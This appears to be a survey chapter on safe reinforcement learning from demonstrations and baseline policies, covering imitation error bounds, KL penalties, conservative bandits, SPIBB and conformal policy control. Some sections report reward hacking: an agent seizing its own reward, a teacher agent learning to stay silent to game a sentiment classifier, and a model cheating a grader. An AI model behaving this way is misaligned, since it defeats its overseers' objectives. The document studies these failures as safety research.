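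A policy with the values (6, 4) would combine one driver's speed with the other's braking. The demonstrations don't certify it, because the true constraint might be that the two features add up to at most 7. The drivers' totals are 6 and 7, but (6, 4) totals 10. The point (2, 1) isn't certified either, even though it is low on both features, because the method doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer. For a feature such as distance from the car ahead, less would be more dangerous. A third safe demonstration at (2, 1) would extend the certificate to the triangle between the three points, but (6, 4) would still be outside it.

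Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies anyone could certify as safe from the demonstrations alone. For any policy outside it, some combination of goals and constraints would make the demonstrators' behaviour optimal and that policy unsafe.

The averages in this argument are averages of whole policies. A driver can achieve the midpoint between two demonstrators by tossing a coin before each trip and following the chosen one throughout. Averaging their actions at each moment instead can be unsafe. If one demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average steering angle leads straight into it.

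The certificate also concerns expected totals, so a policy can satisfy a constraint and still crash on one trip in a thousand if the limit allows it. Estimating those totals takes many recorded trips. With two features, two demonstrators, one constraint and a discount factor of 0.9, Lindner and colleagues' formula gives about 3,700 trips per demonstrator for 95 percent confidence that a policy exceeds the limit by no more than 0.1. Halving that tolerance to 0.05 takes four times as many trips.

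### Where the certificate comes from

The choice of features determines which new behaviour can be certified from the demonstrations. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, one can use a separate feature for every state-action pair, and the linear assumption then holds automatically. But a pair that no demonstrator used has the value 0 in every demonstration, and therefore in every mixture of them, so no certified policy can use it. To certify new behaviour, somebody has to choose broader features, such as speed and distance, and be right that the constraints depend on nothing else. If every driver used headlights at night but no feature records headlights, a policy that drives in the dark without them could be certified.

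An unsafe demonstration does more damage here than a false seed usually does in SafeOpt, where the harm stays at the seed. In the driving example, if the true limit on the first feature is 5, then the driver at (6, 1) was unsafe, and the method wrongly certifies that driver's policy and every mixture that gives it more than three quarters of the weight.

Another way to use demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the demonstrators' goals by looking for a reward that their behaviour maximises. The agent then pursues that reward. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can lead to unsafe behaviour even with perfect data. Suppose a rule allows a shortcut on at most half of all trips, and the demonstrator uses it on exactly half. This behaviour is optimal only under a reward that values both routes equally. Under that reward, taking the shortcut every time is also optimal,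 but it breaks the rule.

They tested their method on a simulated four-way junction. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the agent had to learn to go straight on. In another, the researchers replaced very defensive drivers with very aggressive ones. The policies the method found within the certified set were safe in both tests, and they also performed well with about 200 demonstrations. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

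Two details limit how much this helps in finding a safe starting point. First, when the program found no policy in the certified set, it switched to an extra safe policy that the researchers had supplied, a controller that stops before the junction. Second, the search relied heavily on random exploration, and the certificate covers only the policy at the end of the search. The trials along the way are harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a road.

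### How many demonstrations, and of what kind

Lindner and colleagues need only safe demonstrations because they assume the constraints are linear. Learners without such an assumption may also need to see unsafe behaviour. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, study an agent that uses neural networks to learn a safe set from recorded data and then explores within it. The data include runs that reach the goal and runs that deliberately break the constraints, which the agent uses to learn where the safe set ends.

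They varied the number of demonstrations on three simulated navigation tasks. With fewer than 125, the agent never learned to steer around a block to its goal. With fewer than 50, it failed to pass through a narrow pipe. In a harder version of the block task, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, none of the numbers they tried was enough.

The agents failed because they became too cautious. Agents with little data often missed the goal at first, and training on these failures shrank their safe sets. After 50 updates on the block task, the model classified almost every move as unsafe, and the agent stayed where it started. SafeOpt has the opposite weakness because it never removes a seed from its safe set.

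Quessy and colleagues' remedy, optimistic forgetting, discards the latest 25 episodes when the agent's return over them is too low. With it, 25 demonstrations were enough for the block task, and the harder version became learnable with 125. But the discarded episodes may also contain real evidence of danger, and the comparison between the two versions measures the agents' performance, not how often they hit the block.

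The source of the demonstrations also mattered. Quessy and colleagues compared sets of 200 demonstrations, half of which reached the goal and half of which broke the constraints. The agent reached the goal sooner with demonstrations from a hand-written controller. With demonstrations from an agent that had practised a variety of behaviours without a teacher, it learned more slowly at first, but its safe set was larger and more detailed after 50 episodes of exploration. Competent, repetitive demonstrations therefore make a good starting policy but show little of the surrounding state space.

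The practising agent trained for 4 million steps, some of which involved collisions. Collecting such data with real cars or patients would cause the harm that the safe set is meant to prevent, so much of it would have to come from a simulator.

### Why small copying errors grow

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The copy will sometimes be wrong. Let ε be its average error rate in situations that the demonstrator meets, T the number of steps in a run, and J(π) the expected total cost of policy π, where a step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

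J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra loss of 10. To see why, assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the copy makes its first mistake, it meets the same situations as the demonstrator, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no example to follow. In the worst case, it then does badly at every step, losing up to 100 in total. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.1 × 100 = 10.

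If the copy always recovered immediately, a mistake would affect only one step and the expected loss would be 0.1. Over 200 steps, the expected loss would be 0.2 with immediate recovery, while the T²ε bound is 40. The total loss can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. In this example, the two are equal at 1,000 steps, so the bound no longer rules out complete failure.

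The difference between linear and quadratic growth matters less when errors are irreversible. In both cases, the copy may have up to a 10 percent chance of departing from the demonstrator at least once in 100 steps. If a single departure can be fatal, being able to recover from most mistakes doesn't make that risk acceptable.

Ross and colleagues reduce the growth with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner runs its own policy, an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on all the data so far. If the error rate in these situations is ε, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1 the bound is 0.1 again, but if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is about 100 and the bound returns to 10. The tests included a racing game and *Super Mario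 Bros.*, where crashes are harmless. On a real road, the same procedure would let a partly trained policy drive into dangerous situations so that an expert could state what they would have done.

### When the errors stop growing so fast

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth often disappears without an expert's help during training. Its version of behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model by the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the demonstrator took. The sum of these penalties over a run measures how well the model predicts the entire run. Foster and colleagues can therefore directly bound the chance that the model differs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, instead of bounding the error at each step and multiplying.

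The result requires three conditions. The demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation, the learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss after training on n recorded runs is then at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the highest total reward in a run and |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers. For example, with a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 14,000 recorded runs, the loss is at most about 1 percent of R. If each step can earn a reward of 1, that is a loss of 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000, so the growth is linear.

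This is consistent with the older bound, which keeps the error rate per step fixed as runs get longer. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, longer runs also provide more evidence about the policy, so that rate falls.

Quadratic growth can return when these conditions don't hold. If the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even when the learner can question the demonstrator. The same can happen if each step has its own parameters. If the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy, ordinary behaviour cloning can turn a small mismatch into a loss that grows quadratically with the horizon, and more data will not remove it.

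In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrators were neural networks and each copy had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. The loss did not rise significantly with the length of the run for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did rise in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex demonstrator. Human demonstrators are harder to fit into this theory because people vary their behaviour and nobody can verify that a given network can represent a particular person's policy.

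### Staying close to an imitator

The guarantees so far cover agents that only copy the demonstrator and face the same kinds of situation. Developers usually want more than that. With language models, they often train a base model to predict human text, which serves as a large set of demonstrations, and then improve the model with reinforcement learning. To prevent bad behaviour, they penalise the improved model for differing too much from the base model.

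The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

Here π is the agent's policy, β is the base policy, and the sum runs over all actions a. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on the divergence from a trusted person's policy would therefore rule out everything that person would never do.

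The base policy, however, is only a prediction of what a person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this removes much of the protection. Suppose a trusted employee never deletes a shared folder, but an imitator trained on the employee's records would delete it 1 percent of the time. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a divergence of 0 from it. The employee's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitator looks well trained. But the agent's divergence from the employee is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the employee never does.

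With enough data, one might expect the 1 percent to vanish. In situations the employee has met many times, it should. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns new situations, and they make it for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about the demonstrator. It goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the records, and choose an event that has never happened. Another hypothesis makes identical predictions until the event occurs, after which the demonstrator does whatever earns the agent the most reward.
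2. The records fit both hypotheses equally well, so they can't make the strange one less likely relative to the ordinary one.
3. The imitator gives simpler hypotheses more weight, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest computer program. The strange hypothesis needs only some extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best policy. If this takes Δ extra bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the ordinary one.
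4. Once the event occurs, the agent can act as the strange hypothesis predicts. It pays a penalty for this at the start, but each such action makes the imitator more confident in the strange hypothesis, so the later actions cost almost nothing.

With Δ = 20, for example, the strange hypothesis has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight, and switching to it adds about 14 nats to the agent's total divergence, however long the agent keeps acting on it. Only a tight limit on the agent's lifetime divergence would prevent the switch. Even a small limit per step would eventually allow more than 14 nats in total.

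More demonstrations barely help. They may include some of the simple events that had not yet happened, so the agent may have to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

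A small probability is enough because reinforcement learning can amplify it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base probability of each output x by exp(r(x)), where r(x) is the output's reward relative to the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the base policy produces an output once in a million times and its r is 10 higher than that of every other output, its probability rises to about 2 percent. If its r is 20 higher, its probability rises to 99.8 percent.

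The argument raises a safety concern only if the highest-scoring behaviour is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider this likely for a capable agent, which could, for example, seize control of its own reward. The theorem shows only that a dangerous policy that incurs little penalty exists, and a weak agent might not find it. They acknowledge the main gap, which is that no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, but reply that if extremely careful reasoning has this problem, learning systems may develop it as they become more careful.

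### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation. Another copy of the base model, Mixtral-8x7B, played the student, and the teacher's reward rose with how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The base model also served as the imitator. Each agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for its total divergence from the imitator over a conversation of 256 tokens, the word fragments that such models produce.

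With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget early to establish mutual silence, after which staying silent used very little more. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a long series of them produced a high total reward. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget trying to make the same switch and succeeded only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged pairs of transcripts, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent of cases and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent.

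A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the agent was farther from human teachers than from the base model that imitates them. They did not measure this, since they had no direct access to the process that generated the training text.

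The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple in itself, and no unprecedented event triggered the switch to silence. The evidence also comes from seven training runs with one model, and the researchers discarded one run because the agent had not learned to earn enough reward.

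### An imitator that admits gaps

Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, a common alternative, would be worse, because the agent would then raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy copied the demonstrator perfectly. They propose changing the imitator instead, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

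This pessimistic imitator keeps the hypotheses about the demonstrator that remain reasonably plausible. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose a driver has never met a closed bridge, and two hypotheses remain:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
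| Drive around the barrier | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The ordinary average leaves a 5 percent chance of driving around the barrier, which an agent could amplify. The pessimistic imitator rules out driving around the barrier. Its probabilities add up to only 0.7, and it asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

If the kept hypotheses include the true one, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator, which ordinary imitation does not guarantee. The user can make the chance of losing the true hypothesis as small as they like by keeping more hypotheses, but the hypotheses' predictions then differ more often, so the imitator needs more help.

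Requests for help become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but they may never stop. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, this sum would be finite, yet the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

Nobody has tested this proposal on a language model, because computing the pessimistic imitator exactly is infeasible and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation. Training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns might be a step towards one. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this method where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same plausible hypothesis.

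### What later work adds

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty, but this no longer holds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes omits the penalty. Without it, training doesn't explicitly keep a model close to an imitator, so the question of what that closeness guarantees doesn't arise.

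Developers who do use a penalty have trouble setting its strength. In the teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token. The agent ignored a weak penalty as soon as it found a rewarding strategy, and it learned nothing under a strong one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Qwen3-4B, a small language model that the researchers trained on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of cases under one of the prompts. A strong KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mainly by preventing useful learning, and the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level. This is evidence that staying close to a starting policy can limit learning, but the experiment didn't test whether that policy was close to a human demonstrator.

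*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. The KL penalty is supposed to stop the agent from exploiting responses that the reward model overrates, so the paper trains a reward model that avoids overrating them. With this reward model, agents did better without a KL penalty than with one. The approach no longer depends on the imitator, so the demonstrations no longer provide any assurance of safety. Safety depends instead on how well the reward model scores unfamiliar responses.

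### What the demonstrator had and the agent lacks

Even a perfect copy of a safe demonstrator can be unsafe, because the demonstrator's safety may have depended on something the records leave out.

Whether a demonstrated policy is safe sometimes depends on the environment. In Lindner and colleagues' experiments, the imitation baseline used the same policies that had produced the demonstrations, so it made no copying errors. It still broke the constraints when the researchers changed how the environment responded. Policies that were safe at a junction among defensive drivers were unsafe among aggressive ones. In a grid world, policies that were safe when 20 percent of moves went astray became unsafe when every move worked as intended. A policy that keeps its visits to a restricted square within the limit when some moves go astray may exceed the limit when they all succeed.

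A demonstrator's skill can also make an action safer for her than for an agent that copies it. A surgeon may safely cut close to an artery because she can stop the bleeding if she nicks it. An agent that has learned to make the cut but not to stop the bleeding takes a much greater risk. DAgger's bound has a related weakness, since u measures how much a mistake loses if the expert takes over afterward, and a less skilled agent left on its own may lose much more.

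A demonstrator may also have been safe because of a limitation, such as working slowly. A clerk who looks up twenty customer files a day and opens the wrong one once in a thousand times makes about one mistake every fifty working days. An agent that copies the clerk perfectly but opens a million files a day makes about a thousand mistakes a day.

Inferring constraints avoids some of these problems, because a rule such as "keep out of this area" can apply to agents with very different bodies. Chou and colleagues' method accounts for the demonstrator's physical limits, so it doesn't treat an impossible route as a forbidden one. But if the demonstrator didn't know about a shortcut, the method may still classify it as unsafe, making the agent too cautious.

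Missing knowledge is more dangerous when the agent imitates. Suppose a driver approaches a junction where a hedge hides the pavement from the car's camera but not from her. A pedestrian is about to cross on half of her trips, and she stops on exactly those trips, so every demonstration is safe. But the situations look identical to the agent, and the driver seems to stop at random half the time. An agent that learns this pattern perfectly will stop on half of its trips regardless of whether anyone is there, so on a quarter of all trips it will drive on while a pedestrian is about to cross.

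The pessimistic imitator would not ask for help here, because it doesn't represent the pedestrian, and after enough demonstrations all its plausible hypotheses agree that the driver stops half the time. More records from the same camera would only confirm the pattern. To make the demonstrations useful, somebody would have to record what the driver saw and give the agent a way to see it too.

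## Conservative baseline policies as a starting point

A baseline policy is ready to run and has a known record of acceptable behaviour. Examples include a bank's current rules for approving loans and an airline's existing autopilot. Many organisations have such a policy before they think of training a learning agent. A baseline can also come from a simulator, as it does for the algorithm SOOPER.

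A baseline policy is a natural fallback because it gives an action in every situation, so the agent can always stop experimenting and do what the old policy would do. With demonstrations, an agent has nothing to copy at a closed bridge if the recorded driver never came to one.

However, the policy gives actions for some situations that its track record doesn't cover. Its output doesn't show whether its action at the bridge has worked ten thousand times or has never been tried.

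### Spending part of the baseline's earnings

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company, Zonlex, that earns money from clicks on its website. Its engineers have refined the site's content for years. The manager wants a learning algorithm to look for something better, but Zonlex can't afford to fall more than 10 percent behind its usual revenue at any point.

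The problem is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses one of several actions in each round and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Let μ₀ be the mean reward of the default action and μ(s) the mean reward of the action chosen in round s. In every round t, the agent must satisfy

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

The budget is the left side minus the right side. Each round in which the agent plays the default policy adds αμ₀ to the budget, which the agent can use for experiments.

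Suppose α = 0.1 and the default earns 1 a round. After 20 rounds of the default, the total is 20 and the requirement is 18, so the budget is 2. A trial that earns nothing in round 21 leaves the total at 20 against a requirement of 18.9. A second leaves it at 20 against 19.8. A third would raise the requirement to 20.7, so the agent has to play the default for seven more rounds first.

In practice the agent doesn't know the mean rewards of the alternatives. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. It plays that action only if the budget would stay non-negative even if every alternative were only as good as its lower confidence bound. Otherwise it plays the default. An untried action has a lower bound of 0, so in the example the agent must play the default nine times before trying an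 alternative.

A simpler approach is to play the default until the budget covers everything an ordinary bandit algorithm might lose, and then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), while Conservative UCB only adds a term. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to a baseline policy that chooses different actions in different circumstances.

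A loss budget doesn't protect against a single irreversible error, because such errors can't happen under the model's assumptions. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst an action can do is earn nothing for one round. No state carries over between rounds, so the default is always available afterwards and earns as much as before.

Suppose instead that the trial in round 21 drives Zonlex's customers away for good. The algorithm permits the trial because one round with no earnings fits within the budget, but from then on the default earns nothing either. The total stays at 20, so the company breaks the constraint in round 23, and no later action can repair the damage.

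Allowing for larger losses in the model doesn't solve the problem. If one trial could lose as much as the default earns in 1,000 rounds, the agent would have to play the default 10,009 times before trying it. After that, the constraint would allow the disaster because the accumulated earnings would offset the loss. This is reasonable for revenue, where a good month makes up for a bad day, but not for a hospital, where treating 10,000 patients safely doesn't justify killing one.

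### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

An agent can avoid live experiments by learning from records of the baseline's behavior. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), the agent must use only a fixed dataset to produce a policy that performs at least about as well as the baseline.

An action may look good because of a few lucky results, so the SPIBB method counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must give the action the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

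For example, suppose the baseline in some state chooses A half the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent of the time. The data contain hundreds of trials of A and B but only two of C, both of which went very well. Ordinary learning would always choose C. SPIBB keeps C at 20 percent and, if B looks better than A, chooses B the other 80 percent of the time. In a state with no data, it copies the baseline.

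Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's. This bound is very loose at the thresholds they use. One of their tests is a grid with 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. With a threshold of N = 20 and 95 percent confidence, ζ is more than 100, while the highest possible return is 1. The evidence that SPIBB works with realistic amounts of data therefore comes from the experiments.

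On the grid, the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each and measured the average result and the worst 1 percent. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. The baseline tried some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained only one or two examples of them, and the learner treated these chance results as reliable. SPIBB's worst results were no worse than the baseline, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep learning method produced policies that were worse than the baseline on average, while a version of SPIBB with a threshold of at least 8 improved on the baseline even in the worst tenth of results.

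Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so the new policy may depart from the baseline a little where data are scarce and more where they are plentiful.

In all of this work, a policy is "safe" if its return is close to or above the baseline's. If the baseline injures someone once in a thousand runs, a policy that does the same counts as safe, and so does one that injures people twice as often but earns enough extra reward to compensate. Laroche and colleagues state that they address uncertainty about the environment's parameters, which they distinguish from exploration in a hazardous environment.

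The rule for unfamiliar states also offers only relative safety. If both policies act identically in a state, the new one can't do worse there, but both may do something terrible. People also know little about the baseline in states that are rare in its own data.

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which may not have been recorded. For instance, if a person supervised the data collection, the baseline depends partly on that person's judgment. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the data and still prove a guarantee relative to the true baseline, with little loss of performance in their tests. But the data provide no basis for an estimate in situations they don't contain, so in those situations the agent has a set of demonstrations but no baseline it can run.

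### Setting a limit on harm

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, separate harm from reward and let the user set how much harm is acceptable. Their method uses the safe policy's records to calculate how far a new policy may depart from the safe one, whereas developers using a KL penalty have to guess its strength.

In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a patient's question, and takes an action, such as answering it. The action causes a loss between 0 and some maximum B. The user chooses a tolerance α for the expected loss. The method starts with a safe policy, whose expected loss is at most α, and a new policy trained for higher reward, which may be unsafe.

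Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about a medicine. The safe policy names a dose in 1 percent of its answers and otherwise refers the patient to a pharmacist. The new policy names a dose in half of its answers. The company has 1,000 recorded answers from the safe policy. Ten of them name a dose, and two of those ten doses are wrong. A wrong dose counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0. The company will accept an expected loss of up to 0.03.

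The records make it possible to estimate the new policy's risk without running it. The likelihood ratio of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. For naming a dose, it is 0.5/0.01 = 50. Each recorded dose therefore counts 50 times, so the two wrong ones count as 100 in 1,000, an estimated risk of 10 percent, which is too high.

Instead of rejecting the new policy, the method moves it towards the safe one by capping the likelihood ratio at a number β:

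constrained probability of a ∝ min(new probability of a, β × safe probability of a)

With β = 5, the probability of naming a dose falls from 0.5 to 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The other answers keep their total probability of 0.5, assuming the cap affects none of them. The probabilities then sum to 0.55, so the method rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of naming a dose to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. This is about nine times its probability under the safe policy, so the cap of 5 isn't a strict limit on how far the final policy can depart from the safe one. The guarantee still holds because the method uses the rescaled probabilities when it estimates risk.

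For a language model, nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers. Rejection sampling makes this unnecessary. The new policy drafts an answer, and the program keeps it with probability

min(1, β × safe probability / new probability)

or discards it and asks for another draft. In the example, the program keeps a draft that names a dose 10 percent of the time and keeps every other draft. Out of 100 drafts, about 50 name a dose and 5 of these survive, along with the 50 others. The patient only ever sees a surviving draft, and 5 out of 55 name a dose. The price is extra computation, because the program discards 45 drafts.

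### Choosing the cap

It might seem enough to estimate the risk for many caps and choose the largest one that looks acceptable. But some estimates will be too low by chance, and this rule favours exactly those. Prinster and colleagues guard against the bias in two ways. They search upwards from the most cautious cap and stop at the first failure, so a large cap can't pass if a smaller one has failed. They also add an imaginary next action to the data, with the largest weight any action could have and the worst possible loss. A cap passes if

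(Σ wᵢ lᵢ + w_max B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

where lᵢ is the loss in record i and the weight wᵢ is the probability of the recorded action under the constrained policy, divided by its probability under the safe policy. For the medical assistant, the results are:

| Cap β | Chance of keeping a draft that names a dose | Share of final answers that name a dose | Cautious estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
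| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 12% | 10.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 (no effect) | 100% | 50% | 14.3% |

If the program tries whole numbers, it chooses 5. If the records contained one wrong dose instead of two, it would choose 8. So when harm is rare, a single record can change the result considerably.

The theorem takes this sensitivity into account. Let ε be the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. The expected loss of the constrained policy is then at most

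α + max(α, B − α) × ε

If ε is 1 percent, the limit in the example is about 4 percent instead of 3. The theorem makes no assumption about how losses depend on contexts or actions, whereas SafeOpt needs a kernel and usually a Lipschitz constant.

After several rounds of improvement, the records come from several policies, and the exact weights require a sum over every possible order of the records, which is too large to compute. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample of possible actions. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so the evidence for the approximation comes from experiments.

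### The three experiments

The paper's first experiment, on medical questions, tests a related method for setting a threshold, without a safe policy or a cap. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from four medical collections, the largest with 3,047 questions. GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The method set a confidence threshold and deleted the claims below it, to keep the average share of false claims among the rest below a target.

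A stricter threshold can increase the share of false claims, which makes that share hard to control. If an answer contains three true claims and one false one, deleting two of the true claims raises the false share from a quarter to a half. Prinster and colleagues tested 20 targets between 0.5 and 10 percent, each on 25 random splits of the data. Their method met every target and kept at least as many true claims as the two methods they compared it with, often many more. A language model labeled the claims, so the result concerns claims that the model labeled false.

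The second experiment tests policy control itself on active learning, in which the agent chooses which examples to learn from. The three datasets cover a robot arm (8,192 records), the noise of aircraft wing sections (1,503) and Americans' use of health care (33,005). A learner that seeks out examples it is uncertain about tends to choose unusual ones, and the researchers made unusual records more likely to count as violations. The learner began with 48 mostly typical records, about ten of them for calibration, and then chose ten more, one at a time. Conformal policy control kept violations at the tolerated rate of 20 percent while the learner's prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without any control. Violations had mild consequences, since they only made the measurement noisier.

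The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. The task was to improve sequences of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 32, so that they contained four hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, just as some real proteins are impossible to produce. The safe policy was a small language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements from about 100,000 sequences that a genetic algorithm had found. The researchers then trained it for 20 more rounds with a preference-based method known to produce many infeasible sequences.

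Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80 percent. Conformal policy control kept the share at the level the user chose. Tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials. This supports the claim that caution can help exploration, but such a high failure rate would be acceptable only where failures do almost no harm.

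Another test in the paper's appendix resembles the SafeOpt setting. The safe policy was a bell-shaped distribution over a two-dimensional search space, mostly inside the feasible region but away from the best point. With a tolerance of 40 percent, conformal policy control kept violations below that limit at all three settings of the search algorithm, while the same algorithm without it exceeded the limit. The seed here is a distribution with a measured failure rate, so some of its points can be unsafe without invalidating the certificate.

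### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over contexts and over the records used for calibration. Suppose 2 percent of the medical assistant's patients have kidney disease and all of them receive a wrong dose, as do 1 percent of the other patients. The overall rate is just under 3 percent, so the assistant meets its target. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that an average is less informative about whether a particular action is safe for a particular person. They contrast their approach with Seldonian algorithms, which guarantee with high probability that the policy they return meets its constraints. Seldonian algorithms give more protection against bad outcomes, but they can't make an existing unsafe policy safe to use.

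A limit on the average is also wrong for irreversible errors, because small risks add up over many answers. The user could set a much lower tolerance, but the imaginary worst case would then require a great deal of data. If B = 1 and no record shows any harm, certifying even the safe policy at a tolerance of one in a million takes 999,999 records.

The constrained policy can never take an action that the safe policy never takes, since any cap multiplied by zero is zero. If the safe assistant never recommends a particular drug, the constrained one never will, even if the drug would save lives. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because each constrained policy can only redistribute probability among actions that the previous one already took. In the terms of safe Bayesian optimization, the safely reachable set contains only actions that the safe policy sometimes takes. SafeOpt can move to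 a neighbouring setting nobody has tried because it assumes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much outcomes can differ between nearby settings. Conformal policy control can't take such a step because it doesn't make that assumption.

A language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so formally it could produce almost anything. If the safe policy is a model trained to imitate people, it may give some probability to things no person would do, so staying close to it is weak protection. The cap limits how much more likely such actions can become, and the imaginary worst case accounts for those the records miss. Both protections concern the average loss.

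The likelihood ratio accounts for changes in what the agent does in a given context, but not for changes in which contexts it meets, and for a general learning agent these depend on its own actions. If the new assistant becomes known for naming doses, patients with complicated conditions may start to consult it. Treating a whole run as one action would in principle include such effects, but the ratios for each step are then multiplied together. If the new policy is only 1.1 times as likely as the safe one to take each action in a run of 100 steps, the ratio for the run is about 13,800. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that methods based on such ratios need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

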